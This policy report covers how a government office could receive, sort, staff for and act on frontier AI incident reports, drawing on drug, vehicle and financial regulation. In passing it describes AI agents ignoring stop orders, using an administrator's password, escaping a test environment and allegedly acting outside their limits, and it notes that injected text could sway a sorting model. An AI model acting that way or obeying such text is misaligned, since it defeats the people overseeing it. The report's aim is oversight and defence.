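The PRR is unsuitable for ranking models because it can rise even when nothing about the failure has changed. If Tessel fixed its billing system and 200 billing complaints disappeared, Wren 4 would have 12 reports of ignored instructions out of 200, and its PRR would double to 8.0.

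### How well the screening works

An EMA study retrospectively tested whether screening with the PRR between 2003 and 2007 could have prompted earlier investigations of adverse reactions. It used 532 reactions that regulators had added to the official descriptions of 191 medicines (EMA's study record describes the design). According to PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring*, screening could have prompted an earlier investigation for about 54% of the clinically important reactions. This is a substantial benefit from a simple calculation, but screening would have saved no time in the remaining cases, so regulators still needed their other methods.

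False alarms are far more common than real signals. EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025, some from sources such as scientific papers. That year the EU's safety committee assessed 33 confirmed signals that EMA had validated, or roughly one for every 36 reviews, although some of the 33 may date from the year before. The committee also assessed 27 signals from national authorities. Of the 60 in total, 26 led to changes in the information for patients and doctors, 12 needed only routine monitoring, and 21 were still under evaluation at the end of the year.

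Drug companies' own monitoring of EudraVigilance added little. In a pilot from February 2018 to December 2025, they sent regulators 61 separate notifications of signals they had found there. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The EU has now dropped the monitoring requirement. Companies also report safety findings in other ways, so these figures don't cover everything they find, but an AI agency shouldn't rely on developers to spot patterns for it.

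The choice of threshold matters more than the choice among the PRR, the ROR and the IC. Staff waste time on false alarms if the threshold is low, and find real problems late or never if it is high. If an AI agency screens 20 models for 50 kinds of event, it tests 1,000 combinations, and flagging every interval wholly above 1 could produce about 25 false alarms by chance. EMA's guideline advises limiting false alarms by requiring more reports before flagging a combination, because raising the required ratio could hide a real but modest increase in risk.

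Under-reporting is the hardest problem to measure. Gailmard and colleagues note that voluntary systems suffer from it even when the law protects reporters from liability. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, but estimated that chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 4 million US conversations. The estimate is rough, since it applies OpenAI's published figures to every company's chatbots, and one database entry can cover many conversations. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, the database would still be missing almost all of these conversations.

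Under-reporting distorts a ratio less than a count. If users reported only one in ten failures of every kind for every model, the PRR would stay about the same and its confidence interval would widen. The ratio becomes misleading when reporting is uneven. If a news story made Wren 4's users twice as likely to report that it ignored an instruction, a true ratio of about 2 would appear as about 4.

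### Automated vehicles and the missing miles

A count of incidents is hard to interpret without a measure of how much the technology was used, as crash reports for automated vehicles show. California requires every company that tests these vehicles on public roads to report any collision within ten days and its total autonomous miles every year. Federal regulators also require developers to report crashes quickly, but California's data is especially useful because it includes mileage. If crashes double while miles quadruple, crashes per mile have halved.

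*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these mandatory reports with the AI Incident Database. The database had at most four automated-vehicle incidents in any month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20. In 54% of the months, companies reported at least one collision but the database had no incidents.

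Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles seemed to fall. Abraham and colleagues attribute the counts to growth in driving rather than worse safety. But the evidence for a fall is weak, because a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate were constant. These data don't establish that the vehicles became safer, although a flat count doesn't mean a flat risk when mileage is growing.

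Frontier AI has no equivalent of the mileage report. The closest substitute would be the number of sessions, or hours of agent work, for each model version. Developers already have such figures for billing. SB 53 doesn't require them, but Cal OES could invite developers to include monthly totals in their summaries, and New York's office might require them by rule. Without them, an agency can't tell whether a model that appears in more reports is more dangerous or more heavily used.

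### What transfers to frontier AI

Statistics are of little use for developers' incident reports because there are too few of them. Suppose an agency receives 20 in a year, five of them about Wren 4. Three of those five involve an ignored instruction, compared with four of the other 15. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 2.25, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 6.8, so the agency can't tell whether ignored instructions are overrepresented in reports about Wren 4. More people would get hurt while the agency waited for enough cases to settle the question.

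The regulator should investigate each case. The analyst reconstructs the timeline from the logs, lists rival explanations and looks for evidence that would separate them. She then checks how the same build behaved in its evaluations and whether any earlier incident had the same mechanism. If the mechanism is unusual, two cases can justify a warning, even without a ratio. For example, in both the German wiki takeover in May and the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI's agents allegedly acted outside the limits set for them.

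AI investigators also have an advantage over drug regulators, who can't repeatedly give a patient a dangerous medicine to study its effects. A developer can rerun the same build with the same tools and instructions in a sealed environment. If Wren 4 ignores the order to stop in 15 of 300 runs, the analyst can estimate a failure rate of about 5% under those conditions, which incident reports can't provide, however many there are. If it doesn't fail in any of the 300 runs, the test rules out a failure rate above 1% at 95% confidence, but only under the tested conditions.

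Disproportionality analysis suits the larger stream of public reports, if an agency has one. California's portal is too narrow to produce that many reports, because people who submit them must explain why an event is a critical safety incident. An agency could collect more by accepting reports of lesser failures, or by sharing data with consumer protection offices and public databases. It could then use the ratios from the analysis to choose which failures to investigate individually.

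### Separating harm from exposure

Two proposals from 2026 borrow methods from public health, where officials have long had to work with incomplete counts. Mengesha and colleagues begin with a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and puts the result in one of four categories:

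| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent investigation, perhaps new rules |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep the safeguards and watch them |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the people still affected |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue the current approach |

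If the evidence can't support any of these, the answer is "unclassifiable".

In Mengesha and colleagues' chatbot example, exposure is the number of conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It tripled from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harmful responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of conversations with harmful responses therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, which puts the example in the "mitigating" category. The name is unfortunate, because there were 1.6 million more harmful responses than the year before. Mengesha and colleagues warn that the category must always appear with the underlying numbers. When they allowed for uncertainty, "mitigating" had a probability of only 59%, with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

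The method works less well for the harms that most concern a frontier AI agency. It could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't declare their attempts and nobody reports most of the failed ones. Mengesha and colleagues also say it won't identify new ways AI causes harm. It is more useful to an agency for deciding whether a known problem is getting worse.

Abraham and colleagues place each type of incident in one of six phases: no evidence of any incident, rare, expanding rapidly, common and uncontrolled, common but controlled, and rare because of controls. Each phase is paired with policy responses, as in an epidemic. The statistical models they first used to assign phases did badly. For automated vehicles, the phases based on news reports matched those based on mandatory reports in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

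They therefore propose that a panel of experts make the decision, using the models as an aid. In a demonstration, they used the database and their knowledge of the industry to identify when Waymo and Cruise expanded in California and when Cruise withdrew. This is encouraging, but they identified changes in deployment, not in safety, and they already knew the industry's history. Having an independent panel assess a less familiar technology would test the proposal better.

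A receiving agency could still use the phases in its annual report, since their wording allows for missing data. "No evidence of any incident" leaves open the possibility that one occurred, while readers might take a zero in a table to mean that none did.

### Letting AI sort the reports

AI can do much of the reading in the public queue. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, trained a small language model to match new reports with known events in the AI Incident Database. The correct event was among its top three suggestions for 98% of test reports, compared with 58% for a standard keyword search. The model's success rate fell to 77% when it used only the titles, which is another reason to require a description.

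The 98% overstates how well the tool would work in an agency. When Russo and colleagues trained the model on reports in the order they appeared, the figure ranged from 88% to 95%, and it once fell as they added data. Every test report also belonged to an event already in the database, so the experiment didn't test whether the software could recognize a new kind of failure, which is the most important thing for an agency to notice. Newer and larger models would probably match reports better, but an agency needs to test them on events that aren't in the database.

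Grading severity is riskier than matching duplicates. Suppose 20 of 5,000 public reports are serious, and the software flags 95% of the serious ones and 5% of the rest. Staff would read 268 flagged reports, about a twentieth of the queue, and 19 of them would be serious. They would miss one serious incident, possibly the worst. Mengesha and colleagues compared their own AI sorter with human assessors on two questions and found that it disagreed with people about as much as people disagreed with each other. They call this a sanity check because the sample was far too small to prove that the software was as good as the assessors.

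Their sorter also shows why someone should check extracted numbers. It estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations from 12 matching entries, but nearly all of these came from two entries that described a general problem rather than individual cases.

Three rules would limit the damage from such errors. The software should be allowed to raise a report's priority but not to close a case. A plain word search for the designated events should run separately, so that one system's mistake doesn't hide a report. And staff should regularly read a random sample of the reports that the software ranked low. If they read 299 and find nothing serious, they can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the low-ranked reports are serious. If there are 4,700 low-ranked reports, more than 40 could still be serious.

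People may also submit false reports. Suppose Wren 4 had only three reports of ignored instructions out of 400, the same share as other models. A competitor who added five false ones would raise the PRR to 2.6 and meet the conventional rule for a signal. Someone could also hide a real signal. Adding 400 fake complaints about slow responses to the original 400 Wren 4 reports would lower the PRR from 4.0 to 2.0. AI makes it easy to write hundreds of complaints in different words, so a search for identical text won't catch them all.

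The best defence is to look for facts that a faker can't easily supply. An analyst can ask for the time of the event and check it against the developer's logs, or speak to the sender. The agency can also calculate each ratio twice, once with all reports and once with only the confirmed ones, and investigate when the two results differ widely. It shouldn't delete suspicious clusters automatically, because real victims of the same failure may also write on the same day, using wording from the same online forum.

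Someone can write a report to manipulate the sorting software. If the text includes an instruction to rate the report as harmless, a language model may follow it. The software should therefore only be able to choose codes from a fixed list, not send messages, open links or change other records. The agency also shouldn't use a Tessel model to sort complaints about Tessel. It may not need a frontier model, since Russo and colleagues ran their experiments on a single workstation with a consumer graphics card. A model small enough for that workstation can run inside the agency, so confidential reports never have to leave it.

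## Estimating the workload and staffing the office

Software can sort incoming reports, but people still have to phone the senders, read logs and plan tests. An agency can estimate how many people it needs from the number of reports it expects and the hours each one takes. Nobody has good data on either number for frontier AI yet, so the first estimate will be partly guesswork.

### A worked estimate

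Suppose a state agency expects three reports a month from developers and 40 from the public. Staff spend 60 hours on each developer's report and four on each public one:

> 3 × 60 + 40 × 4 = 340 hours a month

A 40-hour week comes to about 173 hours a month, but leave, sickness, training and meetings reduce that to about 120 productive hours. A workload of 340 hours a month divided by 120 gives 2.8, or about three people.

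Sixty hours may sound like a lot for one report. It could break down like this:

| Task | Hours per developer's report | Hours per public report |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 1 | 0.5 |
| Questions to the sender, developer or victim | 7 | 1.5 |
| Reading logs and transcripts | 20 | 1 |
| Comparison with evaluations and earlier incidents | 6 | 0.5 |
| Planning and checking a rerun of the failure | 12 | 0 |
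| Follow-up reports | 6 | 0 |
| Legal check, decision memo and record | 8 | 0.5 |
| Total | 60 | 4 |

These hours are invented, so a new agency should record its real hours from the first day and redo the calculation after a few months. It can also use those records to decide which task to speed up. In this example, a tool that halved the time spent reading developers' logs would save 30 hours a month, a quarter of one person's time.

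The estimate so far leaves out routine work. If eight large developers each send a summary of internal-use risk every quarter, the agency receives 32 a year. At 15 hours each, the summaries take 40 hours a month. Maintaining the portal, running night drills, revising the form and writing the annual report might take another 80. This brings the total to 460 hours a month, enough work for four people.

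Four people would be enough only if every month were average. If developers' incidents are independent and average three a month, about one month in twelve will bring six or more. Six reports would raise the month's work to 640 hours. Four people can do 480, so the office would start the next month 160 hours behind. It has 20 hours to spare in an average month, so it would need eight months to catch up.

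With a fifth person, the same month would leave a backlog of 40 hours, which the office could clear in about nine days. The fifth person would look underused in most months, and a budget office may well object. Without that person, however, the queue would last most of a year, and every new report during that time would wait behind old ones. Incidents may also cluster more than this calculation assumes, because a jailbreak that works on several models could lead several developers to report in the same week.

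### A month with 400 public reports

After a widely read news story, the public might send 400 reports in a month instead of 40. With three developers' reports, the casework would take 1,780 hours, or the work of about fifteen people, before any routine work, and no agency can hire twelve more people for one month.

The office can instead vary the time it spends on each report. If staff spend ten minutes on each of the 400 and give the full four hours to the 40 most serious, the public reports take about 227 hours. Including the developers' reports, the month's casework needs between three and four people. This only works if ten minutes is enough to pick the right 40, so staff should check by reopening a random sample of the rest when the rush is over.

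The agency should also arrange in advance to borrow people. With a day's training, staff from a consumer complaints office could acknowledge reports and phone senders. They couldn't judge whether a log shows that an agent ignored an instruction, so the permanent staff would have to stop other work to review the logs.

### One seat, day and night

A week has 168 hours. After leave, sickness and training, one employee can cover about 34 of them, so keeping one seat staffed day and night takes about five people. The 120-hour figure would give six, but it excludes time spent on meetings and paperwork, which a duty officer can do between calls.

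The 340 hours of casework do not require five people, and they would spend most nights waiting. A small office should use an existing emergency desk, such as California's State Warning Center, and have its own analysts take turns on call. With five analysts, each would be on call one week in five. The desk's staff would only need to recognize an urgent message, call the sender back and wake the right analyst.

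The agency would have more reason to staff a dedicated seat if it could order a company to act immediately. The November recommendations from the Governor of California would let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. Someone who understands the evidence would then have to be available at any hour, because a mistaken shutdown could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on the model.

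### Six roles in a five-person office

The casework requires at least six kinds of skill, but an office of five doesn't need a full-time person for each:

| Role | Main work | People needed | How to fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty officer | Receives reports, spots immediate danger, assigns cases | 1 | Own staff by day; share an emergency desk at night |
| Investigator | Interviews people, reconstructs events, drafts the decision | 1.5 | Own staff |
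| Model evaluator | Reads evaluation results, plans reruns of failures | 1 | Own staff, with contractors for unusual tests |
| Security specialist | Assesses cyberattacks, protects the agency's files | 0.5 | Borrow from a state cyber team |
| Data engineer | Maintains the portal, schema and database | 0.5 | Share or contract |
| Lawyer | Interprets triggers, confidentiality and sharing rules | 0.5 | Share with the parent department |

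The agency should keep investigators and at least one model evaluator on its own payroll. Without an evaluator, it can't tell whether a contractor's report is any good, and it may have to ask the developer to explain its own evidence.

Contracting has worked well in computer security. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, the US Defense Department's research agency had Carnegie Mellon University set up a coordination centre for computer emergencies. Gailmard and colleagues credit the centre with setting a lasting precedent for coordinated incident response.

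An AI agency will find it harder to hire contractors who are independent of the companies it oversees. Many of the best outside evaluators also work for developers or depend on them for access to models. California has passed laws to recognize independent verification organizations and register AI auditors, which could eventually give Cal OES a list to hire from. Cal OES should still ask each contractor which developers have paid it or given it access, and hire a different one if there is a conflict.

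Sharing staff also carries a risk, because a borrowed expert's main employer comes first. Gailmard and colleagues note that when President Biden ordered federal agencies in 2023 to appoint chief AI officers, many gave the title to someone who already had a demanding job, such as the chief information officer. A half-time security specialist is useful only if the lending team agrees in writing to release that person during an incident, when that team will probably be busiest too.

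Hiring may be harder than finding the money. People who can read a frontier model's evaluation logs can also work for the companies that produce them. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report led by Scott Singer, one has since moved to Cal OES, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. A state can't match those companies' pay, but it can offer work on incidents from every developer, which no single company can, and short secondments for researchers who don't want to leave their field.

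### What governments have budgeted

California's governor asked for two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to carry out SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's March *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Cal OES would have 1,914 positions in total. The same budget included three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations.

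The request describes the money as paying for the two reporting channels, one for incidents and one for internal-use summaries, and doesn't mention analysis. The bill's fiscal estimate had left out Cal OES's costs, an omission the administration blamed on late amendments.

Before a May vote, staff of the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee proposed approving the request unchanged, along with a request for eight positions and $2.2 million at the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs. California planned four times as many positions for the department that enforces the law as for the office that receives the reports.

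Two people have about 240 productive hours a month. If routine work took 120 of them, as in the example, the rest would cover two developers' reports and none from the public. That may be enough under SB 53's current definition, which excluded even the attack on Hugging Face, but not if the Legislature expanded incident reporting as the Governor now recommends. The budget request was written before the attack, so it could not have accounted for that expansion.

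Cal OES could borrow staff from its cybersecurity centre, which was due to get two positions for a separate project on AI and cybersecurity. The centre could lend a security specialist more easily than a model evaluator.

New York has a better source of money but started hiring late. The state announced the first full-time hire for its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in September, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). That was just over three months before the law takes effect.

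DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit and said hiring was under way. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also investigate potential harms from AI. Neither office appears to have published a total headcount.

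Large frontier developers fund DIGIT through a levy. Each pays a proportionate share of the department's costs, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. The amount doesn't appear to be public, but it could be small. California's request works out at roughly $300,000 per position, so an office of five would cost about $1.5 million a year. Split equally among eight developers, that is $187,500 each, less than 0.04% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

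A levy also means the office doesn't have to compete every year with wildfire response and emergency phone lines for general state funds. Banks and insurers in New York already pay for their own supervision, though the companies may complain about doing the same.

Larger public bodies work on frontier AI elsewhere, though none of their budgets is a direct guide to the cost of handling reports:

| Office | Staff | Money | What the figures cover |
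|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | 2 positions | $618,000 a year | SB 53 reporting, as proposed for 2026–27 |
| California Department of Justice | 8 positions | $2.2 million in the first year | Its work under SB 53, as proposed |
| New York's DIGIT | First full-time hire in September 2026; no total found | Levy; no amount found | Registration and reporting |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025 | No figure found for incident reports | All its work, including policy and support for AI development |
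| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About £66 million a year | Research and testing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No confirmed 2026 figure | $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal 2024 | Standards and testing |

The AI Office's total headcount is a poor measure of its capacity to handle incidents, because many of its staff write policy or promote the use of AI. It also contracts out technical work, and in 2025 it offered about €9 million for help assessing risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The UK institute has the technical staff that an agency receiving incident reports would want, but it isn't a regulator, and developers have no legal duty to report incidents to it.

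Gailmard and colleagues described CAISI in 2025 as underfunded and understaffed, comparing its predecessor's $10 million in funding with a single $4 billion investment in Anthropic. That comparison is not very useful for sizing an office, since a regulator doesn't need to train models. Comparing the staff with the expected hours of work is a better test.

### When companies report everything

US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. They can face heavy fines for failing to report a suspicious transaction but none for reporting too many, so they tend to file when in doubt. People in the industry call this defensive filing.

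FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023 and had roughly 300 employees. If all of them had done nothing but review these reports, they would have had less than six minutes for each one.

Critics say most of this effort is wasted. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of suspicious activity reports.

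That figure understates use, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that about 72% had used reports from banks and other businesses in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The survey question also covered other types of report, such as those on large cash transactions.

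Both figures can be right, because one is a share of reports and the other a share of investigators. Neither measures how many reports affected a case. An AI agency can avoid this dispute by recording, for every report, whether it led to a question, a warning, a referral or nothing. At a few hundred reports a year, this would take minutes a week.

Defensive filing would be more harmful for an AI agency than the comparison with FinCEN suggests. Thousands of investigators outside FinCEN search its database, so a report that nobody reads on arrival may still help a case years later. An AI agency would have few outside readers, so a report that its own staff don't read may never be read.

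A single developer could overwhelm a small office. If OpenAI had to file a full report on each of its 80 or more alleged losses of control, and each report took 60 hours to handle, the reports would occupy five people for at least eight months. Staff could save much of that time by grouping incidents with the same cause and investigating each cause once.

The workload depends on the penalties as well as the forms. A developer that risks a $1 million penalty for missing a report, but nothing for sending a useless one, has the same incentive as a bank to file just in case. The agency can weaken this incentive by publishing examples of events that don't need a report and by answering questions before the deadline. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that they don't have to document every decision not to file, which removed one reason for unnecessary filings. An AI agency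 could give similar reassurance in its first month.

### The cyber rule that took years

CIRCIA, the 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, shows how long a broad reporting system can take to set up. It requires critical infrastructure companies to report significant incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but the duty takes effect only when CISA issues a final rule defining who must report and what.

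In its April 2024 proposed rule, CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organizations and produce about 210,000 reports by 2033. It estimated the cost at $2.6 billion, with companies paying $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion.

The government's share is about $5,700 per report. At California's cost of roughly $300,000 per position, that pays for about 27 hours of work. This falls between the invented case's four hours for a public report and 60 for a developer's, but it is only a rough check because CISA's estimate includes technology as well as staff.

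CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026, more than four years after Congress passed the law. Companies had objected that the proposal covered too many organizations and overlapped with other reporting duties. Much of the difficulty lay in defining the duty to report. A lack of money can't fully explain the delay, because CISA had a budget of nearly $3 billion.

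California avoided this by writing its definitions into the law, and SB 53 took effect about three months after the Governor signed it. But the office had a weaker start, because the budget request covered the fiscal year beginning in July 2026, six months after developers' duty to report had begun. New York's office can add reporting requirements by rule, so it could face the same objections as CISA. It should begin with a short rule that covers a handful of companies, and publish its estimate of the hours involved so that developers can challenge it.

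Technology can cause delays too. Cal OES planned to finish a new emergency phone system by 2022, at a five-year cost of $132 million. It has spent $456.6 million since 2019, mostly on recurring charges, and now expects to finish in 2030. Cal OES blames part of the trouble on having four vendors. A portal for a few developers is a far smaller project, but Cal OES's experience is a reason to adapt a system that already works. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states share confidential AI reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Each state could then also avoid hiring engineers to build its own.

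### Starting narrow without missing the warning

An agency with five people can't investigate everything, so it has to decide what to leave out at first. Gailmard and colleagues favour a narrow start and cite the FDA's Sentinel Initiative as a precedent. The FDA uses Sentinel to search insurance claims and medical records for side effects instead of waiting for someone to report them.

Congress set the FDA targets of access to data on 25 million people by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012. The FDA tested its methods in a pilot called Mini-Sentinel before launching the full Sentinel system in 2016. According to Gailmard and colleagues, Sentinel began with narrow criteria for adverse events and expanded as its infrastructure matured. This gave staff time to find out which questions they could answer with the data.

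But the FDA could start narrowly because it already had a broad system. Throughout the pilot, doctors and patients could still report any suspected side effect through the older channels. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, for example, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding through these channels. It then used Mini-Sentinel to compare the drug with warfarin, an older blood thinner, and found that bleeding rates didn't appear to be higher.

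California has only the narrow part, so starting narrow there saves work because the agency doesn't learn of the small failures that might be early signs of a large one.

The agency can keep a broad view with few staff if it varies the depth of its work as well as the scope. Suppose developers sent 50 near misses a month. Investigating each one fully, at 60 hours apiece, would take 3,000 hours a month, or 25 people. If each near miss were instead a three-sentence entry that an analyst read in 15 minutes, all 50 would take 12.5 hours a month, about a tenth of one person's time. One line reporting that an agent had reached the public internet from a test environment would be enough for the analyst to follow up by phone.

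A reader who spends 15 minutes on each entry would still miss some warnings, and developers might describe serious failures blandly. The agency should therefore fully investigate a few randomly chosen entries each quarter. That would catch some bland descriptions and give developers a reason to write honest ones.

A narrow start also risks becoming permanent. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early design choices can shape policy long afterwards, and an office staffed for 20 reports a year will have good reasons to resist taking on 200. When it passes the law, the legislature could set a date for reviewing the scope and require the agency to bring its log of hours to the review. If staff have opened every developer's report within a day for two consecutive quarters and have a fifth of their time to spare, they can take on more. Otherwise, the legislature can use the log to estimate how many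 people a wider duty would need, and fund them before it begins.

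## Turning reports into decisions and passing them to other authorities

Even a well-staffed agency can read a warning and do nothing about it. Two US regulators did this for years, with serious consequences. An AI agency is less likely to repeat their mistakes if it settles in advance who makes each decision and how much evidence that person needs.

### Warnings that regulators already had

Between June 1992 and December 2008, the SEC received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business, according to The Rational Walk's *SEC Madoff Failures*. Madoff then confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The SEC's inspector general concluded that the agency had "more than ample information" to justify a thorough examination (ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Inspector General Report* (2009)). He found no evidence of improper interference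 by senior officials, according to ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says*, which puts the fraud at $65 billion.

The SEC's failures in the Madoff case were in routine work. Staff caught Madoff in contradictions but accepted his explanations, and they never confirmed with an outside party that his trades existed. At one point, two SEC offices were examining his firm without knowing about each other's examinations until Madoff told them.

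In 2011 the SEC opened a single database for tips, complaints and referrals, which a dedicated office now sorts. The SEC received more than 40,000 of them in fiscal 2023. Such a database would have put the complaints about Madoff side by side and shown each office what the other was doing, but it would not have made examiners check his trades. An AI agency therefore needs both a database and a rule requiring analysts to confirm at least one important fact with someone other than the developer, such as the victim or the cloud company, before accepting the developer's account of a serious incident.

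The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, missed a defect in General Motors' ignition switches. The switch could move out of position while the car was running, shutting off the engine and disabling the power steering, power brakes and airbags. NHTSA received complaints about the defect in 2003, some of them well described, but staff categorized them inconsistently, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Detailed Points on DOT Inspector General Report*. By 2007 the agency had information that the defect had contributed to fatal accidents (The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations*).

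GM's recalls began only in February 2014 and reached 8.7 million US vehicles, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts* (2015). The audit's official summary links the ignition switches to more than 110 deaths and 220 injuries. NHTSA's defects office had identified the airbag failures as a possible safety problem but decided not to investigate.

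The office set aside 90% of consumer complaints, according to the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group. It also concentrated on issues likely to end in a recall, the inspector general told the Senate, so staff did much of the investigating before formally opening a case. An AI agency that opened cases only when it expected to win a penalty would have ignored the attack on Hugging Face, which didn't meet California's reporting threshold.

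The auditors told NHTSA to make someone responsible for each potential defect it was monitoring, review those defects periodically, and enforce time limits for deciding whether to investigate (Consumerist's *Another Report Finds NHTSA Failed To Hold Automakers Responsible For Defects* (2015)). NHTSA's head agreed with these recommendations, which are simple enough for any agency to copy.

### How much evidence each decision needs

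An agency should demand more evidence for a decision that would do more damage if it were wrong. Let *C* be the cost of acting on a false alarm and *L* the loss that acting would prevent if the danger is real. If *p* is the probability that it is real, acting is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. Rearranging gives the lowest probability that justifies action:

> Act if *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

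Suppose a confidential warning would cost other developers $20,000 in wasted checks if the danger were not real, and would prevent $2 million of harm if it were. The agency should send the warning if the danger is more than about 1% likely to be real. Shutting down a widely used model might cost $50 million if the alarm were false and prevent $450 million of harm if it were true, so the danger would have to be more than 10% likely to be real to justify a shutdown.

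These amounts are invented, and no official will know *p* precisely at two in the morning. The calculation is still useful beforehand, because it makes officials write down what each mistake would cost. An agency could turn the answers into a table like this one, whose last column shows what Cal OES can do under SB 53:

| Decision | Enough evidence | Who decides | Time limit | Cal OES today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
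| Ask for more | A blank field, or an answer that conflicts with another source | Any analyst | Same day | Can ask, but the developer needn't answer |
| Warn others | A plausible failure that others could share, even if nobody knows the cause | Senior analyst | 2 days | Can send reports to government bodies; the Act doesn't mention warning companies |
| Inspect | Missing answers, or answers that don't fit the logs | Head of the office | 1 week | No power |
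| Refer for enforcement | Signs of a late, false or missing report, or of another violation | Head of the office, with a lawyer | 1 week | Can refer to the Attorney General |
| Call an emergency | A credible danger to life that is continuing or could start soon | Duty officer raises the alarm; a named senior official confirms it | 1 hour | Can mobilize emergency services, but can't order a developer to act |
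| Close the case | A written reason, and a note of what would reopen it | Two people | 30 days | Can close a case, with no deadline |

The table includes closing a case because that is also a decision, and the one NHTSA got wrong. The note on what would reopen the case matters most. If staff had written in 2007 that another fatal crash in which the airbags did not deploy would reopen the file, they could have matched the next such report to it.

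On 15 March, the day Tessel filed its report on the ventilation incident, an analyst would ask it for the exact version of Wren 4. By 17 March the agency would warn other operators whose agents control equipment, because it is alarming for agents to use an administrator's password, whatever the cause. If Tessel then sent logs that didn't match the customer's account of the incident, the head of the office would order an inspection.

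In California the process could stop at the first question, because Cal OES can't make Tessel answer and the Attorney General, who enforces the law, may not know that anyone has asked. A written agreement between the two offices would make this less likely without a new law. Cal OES could tell the Attorney General about any important question that a developer has left unanswered for five working days, and the Attorney General could promise to say within a week whether to pursue it.

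Cal OES analysts should also help draft the demand. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. A request for the logs of one model version between two stated times would be harder to answer that way. But even with an agreement, a subpoena wouldn't be a routine question, because lawyers for both sides will be involved from the start. The penalties also apply only to large developers. The Legislature could solve the problem better by letting Cal OES demand specified records itself, as the AI Office can.

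Emergencies also need a rule for who takes charge as an incident gets worse. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes Chinese guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the work into preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery. China's national emergency plan also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The paper notes that the country's AI rules mostly address harmful content and security rather than catastrophes, so the guidelines are a better model for organizing a response than for deciding what counts as an emergency.

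California has a similar advantage, because Cal OES already coordinates responses to fires and earthquakes. It could assign an official to each level of severity, with the Governor's office at the top.

### One entry point, several, or none

An AI incident may also be a cyberattack, a data breach or a workplace accident, so several authorities may need the report. A single office can receive and forward it, the developer can file with each authority, or one authority can accept a report made under another's rules.

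The US Coast Guard's National Response Center has long been a single entry point for reports of many kinds of incident. It forwards pollution reports to the Environmental Protection Agency, for example, and train accident reports to the Federal Railroad Administration. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, value its simplicity for the person reporting, who doesn't have to know which agency is responsible.

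Calling the center doesn't replace other reporting. Railroads must phone it immediately about some accidents, such as those that kill someone, and must also send the railroad regulator a monthly report, according to GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022). This division would suit AI too. One phone number could take urgent reports, and each authority could collect the details it needs afterwards.

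In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reporting cyber incidents, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Companies could report an incident there once to satisfy several laws, including those on data protection, network security and financial firms' technology. The authorities responsible for each law would keep their powers.

US cyber reporting has no such portal. Wei and Heim count at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, across 22 federal agencies. A company under attack has to work out which ones apply, and no agency can easily combine the reports afterwards.

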